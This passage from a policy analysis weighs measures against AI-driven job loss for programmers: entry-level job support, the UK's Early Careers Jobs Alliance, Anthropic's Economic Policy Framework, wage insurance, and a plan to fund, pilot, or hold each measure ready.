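### Protecting entry-level jobs

Training and wage insurance help workers reach jobs, while other policies try to preserve the jobs themselves. The argument for preserving them is that an employer pays to train a beginner, but a competitor can then hire that person away. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and AI strengthens that reason by making beginners less useful while they learn.

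The earlier hypothetical country shows how a shortage could follow. After AI spread, it had about 1,200 senior programmers and 210 juniors. If 5% of the seniors leave each year, the country needs 60 new ones annually. If juniors take four years to become senior and none drop out, 210 juniors supply only about 52 a year. Firms would run short of experienced staff within a few years, even though no firm had made a mistake from its own point of view. In the fast scenario this argument no longer holds, because AI would also reduce the number of seniors that firms need.

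In June 2026, the UK government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training* announced an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of government, employers, trade unions and young people, backed by £20 million. The alliance is meant to map how entry-level work is changing and advise firms on redesigning it, starting with the technology sector. Its first report was due in autumn 2026. The same announcement included a pilot AI bootcamp in north-west England for school-leavers at risk of unemployment. Those who complete it are guaranteed a paid apprenticeship with a local employer, whereas England's Skills Bootcamps offered only an interview.

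Ministers plan to extend the bootcamp across England in the 2027–28 academic year if the pilot succeeds. They would have to make that decision before the first apprentices had been at work for a year, so they could learn whether employers had kept their promises but not whether the jobs lasted.

In October the government added targets. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026) projects that employers will need to fill around 800,000 technology roles over a decade, and aims for about 200,000 entry-level jobs in that time. It describes 20,000 jobs a year as a commitment by government and employers, but the department's press release from the same day, *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026), calls the figure "an aim", and ministers are still asking more employers to join. The firms already named, including Microsoft and IBM,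 are backing 10,000 opportunities over three years, which the department describes as work experience placements.

The plan needs a quarter of those openings to go to beginners. If AI cut the junior share of openings to 15%, as it did the junior share of teams in the hypothetical country, employers would still create 120,000 entry-level jobs without the plan. The government would have to persuade them to add 80,000 more, or 8,000 a year. If it counted every junior job towards the target, it could report 12,000 a year as progress even if the plan had changed nothing. Hiring is also weak in general. According to LinkedIn research published by the government and cited by SME Web, UK hiring was 14% lower in April 2026 than a year before. Junior posts may therefore fall or recover largely for reasons unrelated to AI or the plan.

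Advice and voluntary pledges cost little, and a subsidy would be a stronger measure. Suppose a beginner costs a firm £26,000 a year and produces work worth £20,000. A £6,000 subsidy would close the gap. If the ministry subsidised 1,000 hires and firms would have made 600 of them anyway, each extra job would cost £15,000 a year. If fast AI progress cut the value of a beginner's work to £8,000, the subsidy would have to rise to £18,000, and each extra job would cost £45,000 a year, assuming firms would still have made 600 of the hires anyway. Nobody has tested this kind of subsidy as a response to AI, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the cost could rise.

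### Income support and better labour data

If AI removes jobs faster than people can move to new ones, the remaining option is to replace their income. The AI company Anthropic (2026) set out one plan in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, which sorts policies by how bad the job market becomes. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish such a framework.

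| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with people changing jobs faster | Wage insurance, training grants tied to employers, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles, investment accounts for every citizen |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, basic payments when benefits run out, possible limits on the pace of displacement |
| Above any past peak | Lasting income support, new taxes, possible basic income or public wealth funds |

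Better statistics, a government unit to track AI's effects and modern benefit systems come before all three. Anthropic cites evidence that longer unemployment benefits in the 2008 recession and the pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage job search. It adds that many American states took months to pay emergency extensions during the pandemic, so preparing the computer systems may matter as much as choosing the policy.

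The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for coding courses. In a country with 30 million workers, if all 100,000 junior programmers lost their jobs, unemployment would rise from 5% to only about 5.3%. The fast scenario could therefore happen to programmers while national unemployment stayed within Anthropic's mildest case. Anthropic also recommends watching other figures, including wages and the number of people who have stopped looking for work.

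The framework distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for labour. Tax credits that keep people in their jobs make sense in a temporary shock, but could delay unavoidable changes if the fall is lasting. Anthropic expects to phase out some early measures if conditions become extreme. However, the temporary and lasting cases may look identical for the first year or more.

Anthropic has a stake in which policies governments choose. It sells AI systems that employers may use instead of staff, and under its plan the government would pay for wage insurance. It supports rules to slow displacement only once unemployment is around 10%, by which time millions of Americans would already have lost their jobs, and it names possible taxes on AI without yet endorsing any. Funding citizens' accounts with shares in AI companies would also give voters a reason to want those companies to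 prosper. Some of its other proposals would burden it, such as requiring AI companies to report how firms use their systems. A ministry can use the ideas after checking the evidence for each. The evidence for wage insurance comes from independent economists.

Anthropic will also put $200 million into a fund for trials and evaluations of public policies, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The money could fill gaps in the evidence, provided that outsiders choose the trials and publish the results. Anthropic's scenario model for 2030 is less useful for comparing policies. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model omits both policy responses and the fall in spending when people lose their income.

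The running example gives a rough estimate of the value of better data. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the ministry's best single choice is the coding course, with an average value of £5,333 a person. If it knew the scenario in advance, it would choose the coding course in the slow and steady scenarios and wage insurance in the fast one, raising the average to £7,667. Perfect information would therefore be worth £2,333 a person, or £2.3 million for every 1,000 people. Real statistics would provide only part of that value, but every programme could use them.

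### The interventions compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence and on the assumption behind each policy. Someone who expects many jobs to remain in care or the trades after fast AI progress could reasonably rate general retraining higher.

| Intervention | Slow | Steady | Fast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short AI course for working programmers | Small gain | Good | Small loss at worst | No results yet |
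| Coding course for career-changers, rebuilt around AI | Good | Fair | Poor | Weak, and mostly from before AI |
| Training tied to employers in other fields | Fair | Fair | Depends on vacancies | Good for the best programmes, mixed for the rest |
| Paid study leave | Fair | Fair for people at risk, poor for others | Protects trainees at high public cost | Demand only |
| Wage insurance | Small gain | Good | Good if lower-paid jobs remain, poor if not | Strong for a small scheme for workers near 50 |
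| Support for entry-level jobs | Little needed | Good | Very expensive | Almost none |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Seldom used | Useful | Essential | Good on spending, but no help with finding a new career |
| Better labour data | Useful | Useful | Useful if fast enough | Reasoning, not trials |

No intervention does well in all three columns, and those with the best evidence are not always the ones that matter most in the fast scenario. Wage insurance comes closest to being robust, but it fails in the conditions that would make longer unemployment benefits essential, so the two work better together than either does alone.

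### What to fund now, pilot and hold ready

A ministry could divide these measures according to how much it would lose by being wrong. The division that follows is a judgement too.

Wage insurance, employer-linked training and better data are worth funding now. Wage insurance should be open to workers of all ages, but the ministry should evaluate it for younger people, because the American evidence comes from people close to 50. The training should copy the features that worked in WorkAdvance and concentrate on fields with vacancies at the end of the course. The ministry should link training records to tax records to see how fast each course's gains fade. Short AI courses for working programmers are also worth funding now because they cost so little.

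The coding course for career-changers should be a pilot. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the ministry draws lots to give 300 a rebuilt coding course and the other 700 wage insurance. By the figures in the payoff table, this pilot would be worth £4.9 million in the slow scenario, £3.3 million in the steady one and £2.9 million in the fast one. The half-and-half mix that did best under the regret rule would be worth £7.5 million, £3.5 million and £1.5 million in the same three scenarios.

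The pilot is worth £1.4 million more than the mix in the fast scenario and £2.6 million less in the slow one, but the slow figure assumes that the coding gain lasts for decades. If the gain fades by 20% a year, as the TAA evidence suggests it might, the mix is worth about £1.7 million in the slow scenario and the pilot about £1.4 million, a difference of only £0.3 million. The lottery would also let the ministry compare the two policies directly. If the coding graduates are still well ahead after three years, the ministry can expand the course with much better evidence than England had. It should offer wage insurance to the coding trainees as well.

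Subsidies for junior jobs should also start as a trial, with recipients chosen by lottery from the firms that apply, because many of the hires might happen without a subsidy. Paid study leave could begin with people in occupations where vacancies are already falling, because the cost of lost work is lowest there.

The legislation and payment systems for longer unemployment benefits should be in place before anyone needs them. The ministry could also prepare larger job subsidies and general retraining places under standby contracts, and set the triggers for each in advance. For benefits, the trigger should include the share of displaced workers who find any job within six months. If that share falls sharply, wage insurance is no longer reaching the people it is meant for, and the ministry should move money from wage insurance to direct income support without waiting for the national unemployment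 rate to rise.
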